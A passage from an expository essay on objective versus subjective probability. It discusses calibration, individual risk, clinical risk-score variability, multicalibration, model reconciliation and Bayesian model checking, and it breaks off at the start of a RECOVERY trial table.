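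On each turn, the second player writes "snow" whenever the forecast is below 50% and "no snow" otherwise. She ends her turn when the average error is at least 25 percentage points on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days. The first player can reduce the error on the next turn, but the second can always raise it again. Mathematicians call a set of sequences topologically small, or meagre, if the second player can always keep the result out of it. In this sense, every forecaster is badly calibrated on typical sequences. Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality requires a kind of arrogance.

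The charge depends on whether topological size is a good measure of what is typical. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that the set of coin-toss sequences in which the proportion of heads settles at one half is also topologically small. An objectivist who believes that a coin is fair is certain that its tosses will form one of these sequences, and so is just as arrogant by Belot's standard. Few people would count that against the objectivist, so the charge is a weak reason to prefer objectivism, even if it is a fair warning about certainty.

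Subjectivists have an even shorter reply, which Zaffora Blando quotes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. If people's probabilities are their degrees of belief, it makes no sense to ask why they should believe that the data won't fall in a set they give probability 0, because they already believe it. The reply is correct, but a person who was certain of something foolish could also give it.

Belot's complaint is stronger for questions that no finite record can settle, such as whether a coin will eventually land only heads. Some people could be so open-minded that, whatever they have seen, some further tosses would raise their probability above one half and others would lower it below. A sequence could move their probability back and forth forever, and Belot shows that they fail to reach the truth on typical sequences. Zaffora Blando proves that reaching the truth is typical for several classes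 of simpler questions, but that every sufficiently complex class includes questions on which failure is typical.

*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that most of the worry disappears if we consider large but finite numbers of observations. Elga's *Bayesian humility* (2015) instead changes the rules of probability. It points out that people who require probabilities to add up only over finite lists, as de Finetti did, may doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that the opinions Elga allows are deceptive rather than modest. Merging can also fail for such opinions, so a subjectivist who uses this defence can't also rely on Blackwell and Dubins to explain why people come to agree.

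### When calibrated forecasters have to agree

The best case for finding an objective probability in agreement comes from Dawid's *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985). Dawid requires forecasters to pass every calibration test that a computer program could run on the actual data, where the program may pick out days by any rule that uses only the past. He proved that if two forecasters use methods a computer could follow and pass all these tests, their forecasts get closer and closer together.

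The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Anna's forecast were at least 10 percentage points above Emma's on infinitely many days. A program could calculate both forecasts each morning and pick out those days. Over those days, Anna's average forecast would be at least 10 points above Emma's. But both have passed the test, so both averages must approach the proportion of those days on which it rained, which is impossible if they stay at least 10 points apart.

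Unlike Blackwell and Dubins, Dawid assumes nothing about the forecasters' initial opinions, and he does not assume that a distribution produced the weather. He suggests that we could regard the forecasts everyone converges on as the correct, objective ones for that sequence. These forecasts look like true probabilities that come from the data alone.

The forecast that calibrated forecasters agree on differs from a true probability in several ways. It depends on the information they use. On days when a forecaster without radar says 30%, one with radar may say 90% or 5%, and each may pass every test based on the information they have. With complete enough information, the calibrated forecasts might all be close to 0 or 1. The statistician Mark Schervish showed that for some sequences no computer program produces calibrated forecasts. Agreement also concerns only the long run. A forecaster could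 change her first million forecasts to nonsense and still pass every test, so the theorem doesn't establish a correct probability for any particular day.

Dawid illustrates this limit with an example about coin tosses. Suppose Anna believes that the tosses are independent, each with probability 0.5 of heads. Emma agrees that they are independent but believes that the probability of heads on the i-th toss is 0.5 + 0.4/i, which gives 0.9 on the first toss, 0.7 on the second and 0.504 on the hundredth. The squared differences between their probabilities add up to about 0.26 over an infinite series. Whenever this total is finite, neither person rules out anything that the other thinks possible, so their opinions about future tosses merge. No record, however long, can conclusively refute one of them without refuting the other, so they will never settle whether the first toss had a probability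 of 0.5 or 0.9. Dawid takes such cases to show that there is no such thing as the true model.

An objectivist can find better evidence in agreement between people who have seen *different* data. Suppose that Anna saw only the first 500 tosses of the tack, of which 352 landed point up, and Emma saw only the next 500, of which 348 did. Anna's probability for the next toss is 0.703 and Emma's is 0.699. Arithmetic did not guarantee that they would agree. If the tack had bent halfway through and landed point up only 150 times in the second 500, Emma's probability would have been 0.313. Their agreement is evidence that the tack behaved in the same way throughout, and a subjectivist has no reason to deny this.

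Whether the stable frequency also reveals a chance of 0.7 on each toss is a further question, and the forecasters' agreement can't answer it.

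## Does one person or one event have a true risk?

We can check whether a tack has a 0.7 chance of landing point up by tossing it another thousand times, but we can't repeat a person's life to check her risk of disease. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that she carried a faulty gene and that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) thinks the figure came from the website of a testing company, which said that people with such mutations had risks of *up to* 87% by the age of 70. That figure describes how often the disease occurs in a group, which leaves open whether it was also a fact about Jolie.

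### Which group does a patient belong to?

Suppose an insurer wants the probability that Alice, who is 65, will die within a year. The annual death rate is 1% among women her age, 1.5% among those who also have high blood pressure, and 0.7% among those who have high blood pressure and swim every week. Alice belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call such a group a reference class, and they call the problem of choosing one the reference class problem.

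Using everything known about Alice doesn't solve the problem, because each added detail shrinks the group until it contains only Alice, and its death rate is then 0 or 1. Dawid considers whether the rate might stabilize before that point, at a value he calls a "deep" risk, but he sees no reason why it should and little evidence that it does.

A person can belong to two groups, neither of which contains the other. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of the other students failed statistics. A subjectivist who knows only Karl's record can defend a 10% probability that he will fail, and one who knows only the statistics results can defend 40%. Someone who knows both must combine them, and there is no obvious way to do so.

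Suppose Karl could resit the exam forever, and each failure lowered his confidence while each pass raised it, just as Pólya's urn gains a ball of whatever colour comes out. His long-run failure rate would then depend on how his first few attempts happened to go. It would be odd to call that rate his real risk on the first attempt, because nothing would have fixed it yet.

### From groups to people, and from people to groups

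Dawid calls the usual approach "group to individual". A statistician chooses some characteristics, finds people who match Alice on them, and assigns her their death rate. Dawid and a co-author call the result an "individualized" risk, to distinguish it from an individual one. A frequentist could treat it as Alice's own risk only if the chosen characteristics included everything relevant. A subjectivist could do so only if Alice were exchangeable with the others, which she is not once the subjectivist knows something extra about her. Dawid thinks neither condition is fully realistic.

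The opposite approach, "individual to group", starts with a probability for each person, however someone arrived at it, and checks these probabilities against what happens in groups. Calibration tests rule out most sets of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster knows only which of nine categories a violence questionnaire puts each released prisoner in. The forecasts can pass every test based on that information only if each prisoner's probability equals the reoffending rate in their category.

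This does produce a number for each person, but the number depends on the information used and is fixed only in the long run, as with the weather forecasts that pass every calibration test. If the questionnaire puts 200 prisoners in a category where 40% reoffend, an interview might divide them into 100 of whom 20% reoffend and 100 of whom 60% reoffend. For a man in the second group, 40% is then correct given the questionnaire alone, and 60% is correct given the interview as well.

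Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. If he had to assess a prisoner for parole, he would state the odds at which he would bet and invite others to check his past forecasts. He also sees a case for ignoring some information, because forecasts based on a few characteristics are easier to check. A law could specify which characteristics to use.

### Six scores for the same patient

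Doctors in England have used a formula called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's probability of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. National guidelines recommended considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for patients whose estimate was 10% or more. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019) examined how much a patient's score depends on how researchers build the formula.

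They took the records of 3.86 million patients from general practices, none of whom had cardiovascular disease or took statins at the start. They set aside 200,000 patients for testing, used the rest to fit a formula with the same variables as QRISK2, and then added variables in stages. The table follows the women whose risk was between 9% and 10% under the first formula. The last column gives Harrell's C, a common measure of accuracy. It is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher score falls ill sooner.

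| Formula | What changed | Range of scores for the middle 95% of these women | Harrell's C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ingredients of QRISK2 | 9–10% | 0.86 |
| B | Migraine, severe mental illness and other conditions from the newer QRISK3 | 8.0–13.5% | 0.87 |
| C | Alcohol abuse, anxiety, use of health care | 7.7–16.1% | 0.87 |
| D | Year in which the patient's records began | 4.9–15.0% | 0.87 |
| E | Region | 4.6–15.5% | 0.87 |
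| F | Better estimates of missing measurements | 4.4–16.3% | 0.87 |

The usual confidence interval for formula A's scores in this group was only 9.1% to 9.9%, so it did not reflect the variation. Pate and colleagues estimated that replacing formula A with formula F would move about 3.8 million people in England from above the 10% threshold to below it.

Most of that shift comes from the calendar year. The rate of disease fell by about 4% a year, so a patient whose records began in 2015 had roughly half the rate of a similar patient from 1998. If the trend is real, and not a result of changes in record-keeping, formula A overestimates the risk of recent patients, and data could show this. Much of the remaining spread is what Dawid would expect when one formula uses more information than another. A score of 9.5% can be right for a group even if a formula that uses more information would give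 its members anything from 4% to 16%.

Other studies vary the method of analysis. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) applied 19 techniques to data on 3.6 million English patients. Patients with a QRISK3 score of about 10% got between 2.9% and 9.2% from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and between 2.4% and 7.2% from a neural network. Harrell's C was again about 0.87 throughout. But some of this disagreement comes from a mistake, because some techniques counted patients who left the study early as healthy for the full ten years, which made their estimates too low.

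*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compares five techniques, using the same six facts about each of 6,087 patients who might have had a blood clot in a deep vein. The techniques were about equally good at ranking patients. For one patient, a standard regression formula gave a probability of 0.36, a neural network 0.37 and a random forest 0.03. The random forest was badly calibrated, though, while the regression and the neural network were well calibrated and nearly agreed. For another patient, these two gave 0.011 and 0.012, while a slightly different regression gave 0.028. That small gap matters because it crosses the 0.02 threshold that doctors commonly use.

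Scores can also vary depending on which patients happened to be in the study. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues used the same method to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, first with data from 40,830 patients and then with data from 500 of them. With the smaller sample, one patient's estimated risk was 0.24, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.58. The larger sample gave much more stable estimates.

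An objectivist can accept this evidence, since imperfect formulas would err in different directions even if each patient had a true risk. But the evidence refutes the common argument that a formula that performs well overall must be close to each patient's true risk. Two formulas with nearly the same Harrell's C can give the same woman risks of 5% and 15%, which can't both be close to her true risk.

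### Two defaults among three borrowers

Höltgen and Williamson imagine an extreme case in which only three borrowers share a favourable profile and two of them default. If the true distribution is just the record of the whole population, the true probability of default for this profile is 2/3.

But that population includes future borrowers as well as past ones, so the right probability for the next person with the profile depends on which of the three the lender has already seen. If both defaulters came first, the remaining person will certainly repay, and a lender who relied on 2/3 would turn away a safe customer. If one of the first two defaulted and the other repaid, the remaining person will certainly default. The right probability would be 2/3 only before any of the three had applied, when nobody could have known it. If a fourth person with the profile appeared, the "true" probability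 would become 1/2 or 3/4.

The lender can instead combine the three results with the default rate among similar borrowers. Suppose 2% of those borrowers default, and the lender gives that rate as much weight as 100 loans. After two defaults in three loans, the estimate for the rare profile becomes 4/103, or about 4%. This low estimate is sensible because, in a large population, some small groups will have many defaults by chance. If every borrower had a 2% probability of default, two or more defaults would occur in only about one in 840 groups of three, but that is still about 120 of every 100,000 groups.

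Giving the similar borrowers the weight of 100 loans is a judgement. A lender who gave them the weight of only ten would estimate 17%. So the reference class problem remains, as a question about how much similar people should count.

The example is a strong objection to the view that true probabilities are frequencies in an actual population. It has little force against the view that they are propensities, because people who hold that view don't expect three people's results to reveal one.

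### Predictions that no test can tell from reality

Some computer scientists now ask whether anyone could show that predicted probabilities are false, rather than whether they are true. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board sees a patient's file and an outcome, which is either what really happened or a computer's random draw using the program's probability for that patient. The program passes if the board can't tell which.

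More exactly, let a test A be any procedure that accepts or rejects a pair consisting of a person and an outcome. The program satisfies the definition for a given class of tests if, for every A in the class,

|P(A accepts a real pair) − P(A accepts a simulated pair)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number chosen in advance.

Suppose a program gives every patient a 0.5 probability of dying, 40% of patients are over 60, and 70% of those over 60 die. One test accepts a patient-outcome pair when the patient is over 60 and dies. It accepts 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, of real pairs and 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, of simulated ones. The gap is 0.08, so the program fails if ε is 0.01. Raising its predictions for patients over 60 to 0.7 closes the gap. Dwork and colleagues prove that repeating this kind of correction eventually leaves no test in the class with a gap larger than ε.

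They define four levels of access for the board. At the first, it sees only patients and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's predictions for those patients. At the third, it can also ask for predictions about any patient it chooses, and at the fourth it can read the program's code. The second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a long list, such as women over 60 with diabetes. This is a practical response to the reference class problem, because the program doesn't have to choose one group for Alice. Its predictions must be calibrated in every listed group she belongs to.

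At the first two levels, a more complicated reality doesn't require the program to be more complicated. At the higher levels it sometimes does, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a program freely, not just see its past predictions.

A program can pass every feasible test and still give wrong probabilities. Suppose half of all patients are certain to die, the other half are certain to survive, and no feasible test can tell them apart. A program that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 will pass, although 0.5 is wrong for every patient. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a program can be wrong in ways no efficient inspection would reveal.

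### Making two models agree

Two programs could pass a limited set of tests and still disagree about Alice's risk. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that the disagreement provides a new test.

Suppose two models differ by more than ε on a share α of the population. In at least half of these cases the same model gives the higher number. This group contains at least α/2 of the population, and the models' average predictions for it differ by more than ε. The group's actual rate can't be close to both averages, so at least one model is wrong about it by ε/2 or more. Shifting that model's predictions for the group by the size of its error reduces its average squared error by at least

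(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

Either the models then agree about most people, or their disagreements provide another group to check. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end, and it ends only when the models agree about most people.

For example, take 1,000 patients in four groups of 250. One model knows only their ages and the other only their blood pressure:

| Patients | Age model | Blood-pressure model | Both after reconciliation | Actual rate of disease |
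|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, high pressure | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Older, low pressure | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Younger, high pressure | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Younger, low pressure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Both models start out perfectly calibrated, each with an average squared error of 0.15. They disagree about the two middle groups, and correcting both against the data there lowers the error to 0.145. The process then stops because the models agree, although both are still wrong about the first and last groups. Roth and colleagues say that their method guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be right. A further calibration check would help here, because 40% of the patients who are now assigned a risk of 0.3 fall ill.

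Their result makes the medical evidence less alarming. Researchers usually search for the best model within a fixed family, such as regression formulas of a certain kind, and a family can contain many equally good models. Reconciliation can produce a model outside the family, so when two models give a patient different scores, the patient's final score need not depend on which one the researcher chose.

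Two models may still disagree about some patients after they are reconciled. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who is among the 1% of people for whom this happens. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is better for Kasey, which is practical because there are few such people. This is a reasonable policy, but it does not establish a true risk for Kasey.

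Höltgen and Williamson object that work of this kind assumes an endless supply of data from one stable distribution. They also doubt that it can keep improving predictions about people with unique profiles. That doubt applies more to hopes of reaching the truth than to the agreement theorem, which holds however detailed the profiles are. The first objection is more serious, because two models reconciled on patients from 1998 might agree almost perfectly and both estimate far too high a risk for patients in 2015.

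### A risk that nobody can measure

Neither of these results defines a true individual risk. Dwork and colleagues and Roth and colleagues both write as if each person had one, but they allow all the true risks to be 0 or 1, and their guarantees hold whatever those risks are. The corrections use only how often outcomes occurred in large groups. So predictions can be tested and improved without individual risks, although applying the results to new people still requires assuming that they resemble the earlier ones.

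Someone who believes in propensities can reply that Alice has a true risk that nobody can measure. This position is coherent. Many real quantities have never been measured, such as the temperature at a particular spot on a day in 1500. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) describes a model in which every person has a distinct risk, which need not be observable, and a group's risk is the average of its members' risks.

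The comparison is imperfect, because we know what a thermometer would have done on that day. Roth and colleagues describe two cases. In one, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the other, God decided at random, before the start of time, that it would certainly rain on half the days and certainly stay dry on the others. No weather record could distinguish these cases, but a believer in propensities has to say that there is a fact about which one is real.

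If Alice's unmeasured risk depends on a description of her, such as her age and blood pressure, different descriptions give different risks, and we face the reference class problem again. If it depends on her complete physical state, it may already be close to 0 or 1, like the physical chance that a candidate will win an election.

People easily confuse an uncertain outcome with an uncertain risk, as a dispute about predicting violence shows. In 2007 the psychologist Stephen Hart and two colleagues argued that risk scores can be precise for groups but nearly useless for individuals. They compared this to a game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Over 10,000 deals they put the player's winning rate between 74% and 76%, but for a single deal they gave an interval from 12% to 99%. Dawid answers that the probability of winning a single deal is still 75%, even though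 the player will either win or lose. Hart's argument is stronger for prisoners than for cards, because no process like shuffling gives each prisoner a known risk, but the interval doesn't measure that difference.

Belief in true risks can have harmful practical effects. Höltgen and Williamson quote the Austrian employment service, which defended a formula for allocating job training by saying it followed "the real chances on the labour market". In their view, such language hides the choices behind a formula, including which attributes to record and whom to count as similar. An objectivist can reject the service's defence too, because a true risk that nobody can measure does not justify a particular formula.

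The lender with 100 borrowers had little reason to care whether the risk was spread evenly or concentrated in a few people, but patients may care. Suppose 100 patients have a well-calibrated score of 10%, and a drug prevents a quarter of the illnesses that would otherwise occur. Treating all of them prevents two or three cases, whether each patient has a 10% risk or ten are certain to fall ill without the drug and the rest are safe. In the second case, 90 people take a drug that cannot help them. Someone who believes in propensities can say that this matters to those 90 people and is a reason to look for a test that would identify them. A subjectivist would look for the same test, but would describe it as a search for information that would change the forecasts.

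## How to check and use a model if no process generated the data

De Finetti held that no experience can prove a probability right or wrong, which makes it hard to see how a subjectivist could check a statistical model. If the model only expresses Anna's beliefs, she can't use the data to show that it misdescribes the process that generated them, because she doesn't think there was one. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) report in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that they have more than once met Bayesian statisticians who concluded that such models could not and should not be tested, and who had no interest in whether their own models fitted the data.

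### Five ups and then five downs

Suppose the tack lands point up on the first five of ten tosses and point down on the last five. Anna regards the tosses as exchangeable, so once she knows that five landed point up, all 252 orders are equally probable for her. Only two of them, five ups then five downs and the reverse, have as few as two unbroken runs, so her probability of so few runs is 2/252, or about 0.008. The calculation doesn't involve her prior, so Bob and Emma get the same number.

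Most people would now suspect that the tack bent halfway through, or that someone swapped it. But if Anna was certain that the tosses were exchangeable, Bayes' theorem can't lead her to that suspicion, because a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero keeps it whatever the data. She gives point up a probability of 6/12 on the next toss, just as she would if ups and downs had alternated. She had the same problem in the game of red or blue.

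Strictly speaking, nothing has contradicted her. She gave the same probability to each of the 252 orders, including more jumbled ones such as 1001011010. The long runs are suspicious only in comparison with another idea of how a tack might behave, so anyone who finds them suspicious was not quite certain of exchangeability to begin with.

### Leaving some probability for alternatives

One answer is that Anna should never have been certain. The British statistician Dennis Lindley suggested in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* that zero probabilities are "in a sense, unreasonable". Statistics How To quotes his advice to leave a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Someone who gave the idea zero probability would not change their mind even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

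Suppose Anna had hedged as Dev did with his alternating coin, giving probability 0.99 to exchangeable tosses with her uniform prior and 0.01 to a "sticky" tack that repeats its last result with probability 0.9. The ten results have probability 1/2,772 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1, or about 0.0215, under the second, which is about 60 times as high. Her probability for the sticky tack rises from 0.01 to 0.38, and her probability that the next toss lands point up is 0.35 instead of 0.5. If she had given the sticky tack a prior probability of only one in a million, seeing the same pattern of ten eight times in a row would raise it to 0.84.

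This works only for alternatives that Anna thought of in advance. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, sees a case for making models as big as computers can handle. He also warns that choosing a model after looking at the data can make the conclusions seem more precise than they are. If Anna thinks of the sticky tack only after seeing the runs, she uses the same ten tosses both to come up with the hypothesis and as evidence for it.

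Lindley calls it "unsound to refer to the true model", but he gives a subjectivist two ways to criticize a model: scoring its predictions once the outcomes are known, and checking whether its probabilities are consistent with each other. In one of his examples, someone gives A a probability of 0.7 if B is true and 0.4 if it isn't, and gives B a probability of 0.5 if A is true and 0.3 if it isn't. The first three numbers imply that the last should be 0.22, so at least one of the four has to change.

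Anna could try to cover everything she hasn't thought of with a single extra hypothesis. Savage proposed this in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces. The statistician George Barnard had objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data, and Savage replied that the list can always end with "something else". Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Lindley answered that his conclusions were conditional on the hypotheses he had listed, and that he didn't care how much probability the others had, "as long as it is not one".

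Barnard's question is serious because the probability of "something else" depends heavily on what it means. Suppose Anna gives 0.01 to "something else" and 0.99 to exchangeable tosses. After the ten results, her probability for "something else" is 0.03 if it makes all 1,024 records equally probable, 0.38 if it means the sticky tack, and 0.97 if it means a mechanism that was certain to produce five ups and then five downs. Lindley's reply is enough for comparing the listed hypotheses, whose probability ratios don't depend on the unlisted ones, but it doesn't help Anna decide whether to abandon the whole list.

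### Treating the model as a conjecture

Gelman and Shalizi say that every model used in social science is false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. Following statisticians such as George Box and Donald Rubin, they treat a model as a conjecture to test and improve, and they don't ask how probable it is.

Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The statistician fits the model, simulates many new data sets from it and compares them with the real one. If T is some feature of the data, such as the number of runs, one way to make the comparison is to calculate

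Pr(T(yʳᵉᵖ) > T(y) | y),

where y is the real data set and yʳᵉᵖ a simulated one. A result very close to 0 or 1 means that the real data are unusual in that respect.

Anna's uniform prior and ten results give a Beta(6,6) posterior. If she simulates records of ten tosses from it, about 4.6% of them have two runs or fewer. This is more than 0.8% because the simulated records need not contain five ups, and a record of ten ups has only one run. Statisticians disagree about whether such checks are too lenient. Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer to compare graphs.

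Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of income and voting in the United States. The first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Its curves didn't match the survey averages, so the researchers let the effect of income vary by state. They learned that the difference between how rich and poor people voted was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they turned to ethnic groups after the 2008 election, the second model failed as well, and they expanded it again.

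Bayes' theorem could not have led them to do this, since it only redistributes probability among the hypotheses in a model. Gelman and Shalizi compare the scientist to an employer, and the Bayesian calculation to an agent whose work the employer must check. On this view, Anna can drop the assumption of exchangeability when it fails a check.

This answer creates a problem for subjectivists. Gelman and Shalizi point out that most statisticians don't believe their models, so their degree of belief that some θ in the model is right is 0, not 1. Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as an assumption that keeps estimates from depending too much on details of the data, not as anyone's opinion. The probabilities in the model are then neither chances nor degrees of belief, so the sure-loss argument is no longer a reason for them to obey the rules of probability.

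Gelman and Hennig want researchers to state clear conditions for testing and falsifying their models, though they admit that limited data can only make a failure more or less probable. In Celeux, Jewson and colleagues' *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"* (2017), the statistician Christian Robert agrees that nobody should believe any model is true, but he thinks Gelman and Hennig examine this approach less critically than its rivals.

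Someone also has to choose T, which takes the same judgement about purpose as Davies's and Hennig's tests of adequacy.

### Beliefs nobody has time to work out

The statistician Michael Goldstein gives an answer closer to de Finetti's. A person would need to specify far more probabilities, far more precisely, than anyone has time to work out in order to state her beliefs about a complicated subject in full. The model she writes down therefore only approximates what she would believe after unlimited reflection. Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, adopt this view and use "the data generating process" to mean those considered beliefs. They find it hard to argue that nature really uses a simulator to generate observations.

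A model is then wrong if it departs from the beliefs its owner would reach with enough thought. If Anna had thought harder, she would have remembered that tacks bend, and she does remember it when she sees five ups followed by five downs. This definition gives "misspecified" a meaning without a true process, and the probabilities are still degrees of belief. But nobody can check what they would believe after enough thought. After a surprise, Anna may easily mistake hindsight for what she would have thought beforehand, and even unlimited reflection might not lead to a single answer.

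Bernardo and Smith distinguish three settings, which differ in what a person believes about the models on their list:

| Setting | What Anna believes | How she can compare the models |
|---|---|---|
| M-closed | One of the models is right, but she doesn't know which | By their posterior probabilities |
| M-complete | None is right, and she can write down a fuller model of her beliefs, but it is too complicated for everyday use | By how well the fuller model implies each will predict |
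| M-open | None is right, and she has no fuller model | By how well each predicts data that she didn't use to fit it |

Jewson and colleagues place most real statistical work in the M-open setting.

### Averaging models that are all wrong

Bayesian model averaging combines the forecasts of several models, weighting each by its posterior probability. This is sensible in the M-closed setting, but it can mislead badly when no model on the list is right. Suppose Anna considers only two models of the tack, θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.8, and gives each a probability of one half, but the tack lands point up 60% of the time.

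| Tosses seen | Weight on θ = 0.4 | Forecast for the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 up in 10 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 60 up in 100 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| 600 up in 1,000 | more than 0.999 | 0.40 |

Anna's forecast matches the long-run proportion before she has any data and gets worse as the data accumulate. The model with θ = 0.4 is closer to that proportion in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so its weight approaches 1. An equal mixture of the two models would have predicted much better, but posterior probabilities measure how well each model predicts on its own. Gelman and Shalizi note that the posterior may not converge. If the tosses were i.i.d. with θ of about 0.613, the two models would be equally close, and the weight would swing between them forever.

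*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes spreading probability over parameter values according to how well they predict in combination. In its example of golf putts, an ordinary Bayesian posterior for the effect of distance concentrates around one value, while the new posterior has two peaks, which could correspond to two groups within the data. For Anna's two models, the same idea would keep the weights near one half. The weights would then describe a useful mixture, not how strongly she believes in each model.

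### Updating by a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker published a method in 2016 that doesn't need a model of the data at all. The person chooses a loss ℓ(θ, x), which says how bad the value θ is when the observation is x, and defines the quantity of interest as the θ with the smallest expected loss. Squared error leads to the mean, for example, and absolute error to the median. The update is

π(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) exp(−w × total loss of θ on the data),

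where π(θ) is the prior and w is a positive number that sets how much the data count. This is the rule Anna used to reweight her ten weather forecasters, with w in place of η, and Bayes' theorem is again a special case.

Suppose five patients recover in 3, 4, 5, 6 and 30 days. A doctor who uses a normal model is in effect using squared error, and with a flat prior the posterior centres on the mean, 9.6 days. If the doctor uses absolute error instead, the posterior centres on the median, 5 days, and the doctor doesn't have to say what distribution recovery times follow.

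The difficulty is choosing w. The total absolute error is 29 at 5 days and 40.8 at 9.6 days. With w = 1, the data favour 5 days by a factor of about 130,000, and with w = 0.1 by a factor of about 3. Switching from days to hours would multiply every loss by 24, so w would have to change. In an ordinary model the likelihood determines the scale, but here someone has to set w so that they would be willing to bet at the resulting odds, as Jewson and colleagues require.

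Jewson and colleagues keep a model but change the loss. Standard Bayesian updating penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. When an outcome occurs, lowering its predicted probability from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the penalty as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.1. A few extreme observations can therefore determine the fit, even when the person using the model cares mainly about typical cases. They recommend choosing a loss that suits the purpose. In his contribution to the 2017 discussion, Jewson adds that researchers should record this choice as one of their subjective judgements.

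Their argument has a gap for subjectivists. They define the target as the θ with the smallest expected loss under a person's considered beliefs, but they estimate it from losses on the actual data. The estimate is close to the target only if the data turn out roughly as the person expected. An objectivist would say that the data come from the distribution that defines the target, but a subjectivist has to rely on having good judgement.

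### Filling in the missing observations

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from forecasts without writing down a prior on a parameter. They argue that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations. If Anna could see every toss the tack will ever have, she would know the proportion that land point up, so her uncertainty about that proportion is uncertainty about the tosses she hasn't seen.

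Suppose Anna has seen seven ups in ten tosses. Her rule gives the next toss a probability of 8/12 of landing point up, so a computer draws an imaginary result with that probability. If the result is up, her next forecast is 9/13, and if it is down, 8/13. The computer keeps drawing results and updating the forecast for thousands of tosses. The final proportion of ups is one possible answer. Repeating the whole procedure many times gives a distribution of answers, which Fong and colleagues call a martingale posterior. With Anna's rule, it approaches Beta(8,4), the posterior she would get from Bayes' theorem and a uniform prior.

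A martingale is a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the current one. Anna's forecasts form a martingale, because 8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 8/12. Each imaginary series of her forecasts therefore converges, and she cannot expect her forecast to rise or to fall on average.

The method suits de Finetti's philosophy because every probability in it concerns something observable, and the computer can stop after simulating 1,000 tosses if the tack will break then. The forecasting rule doesn't have to come from a model with a likelihood or make the tosses exchangeable. Fong and colleagues still refer to an unknown true distribution, but the procedure doesn't use one.

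*Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) calls martingale posteriors "prior-free", meaning that nobody specifies a prior on the parameter. But choosing a forecasting rule still involves an opinion about the future, and a bad rule gives absurd results. If Anna always moved her forecast one tenth of the way towards the latest result, her forecasts would still be a martingale, but in every imaginary future they would drift to 0 or 1. If her forecast started at 8/12, two thirds of those futures would end with the tack landing point up practically every time.

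The method doesn't detect a wrong model either. After five ups and five downs, Anna's rule gives Beta(6,6) whatever their order, so runs in the data don't affect the imaginary futures. Fong and colleagues describe misspecification as an open question for their framework, although one special case behaves well under misspecification. This is the Bayesian bootstrap, which builds the imaginary future from the values already observed.

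Recent work has mostly extended the range of forecasting rules. *TabMGP* (2025) uses TabPFN, a neural network already trained to make predictions from tables of data. The paper treats the name "martingale posterior" as something of a misnomer, because a rule can break the martingale condition and still produce forecasts that converge. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) also relaxes the condition. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) applies the approach to events that occur at a varying rate, and *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) applies it to sorting data into groups.

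Any real computation has to stop at a finite imagined population. *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) stops when that population is ten times the size of the sample. In the thumbtack example, that means a population of 100 tosses, and the simulated forecasts would have about 88% of the variance of the full posterior.

### Dexamethasone for Covid-19

The RECOVERY trial tested treatments for people hospitalized with Covid-19 in Britain. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) report its final results for dexamethasone, a steroid. Between March and June 2020, a computer assigned 2,104 patients to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone, in a ratio of one to two. The table gives deaths within 28 days. The rate ratio compares the daily death rates in the two groups after adjusting for age.

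| Breathing support at the start | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
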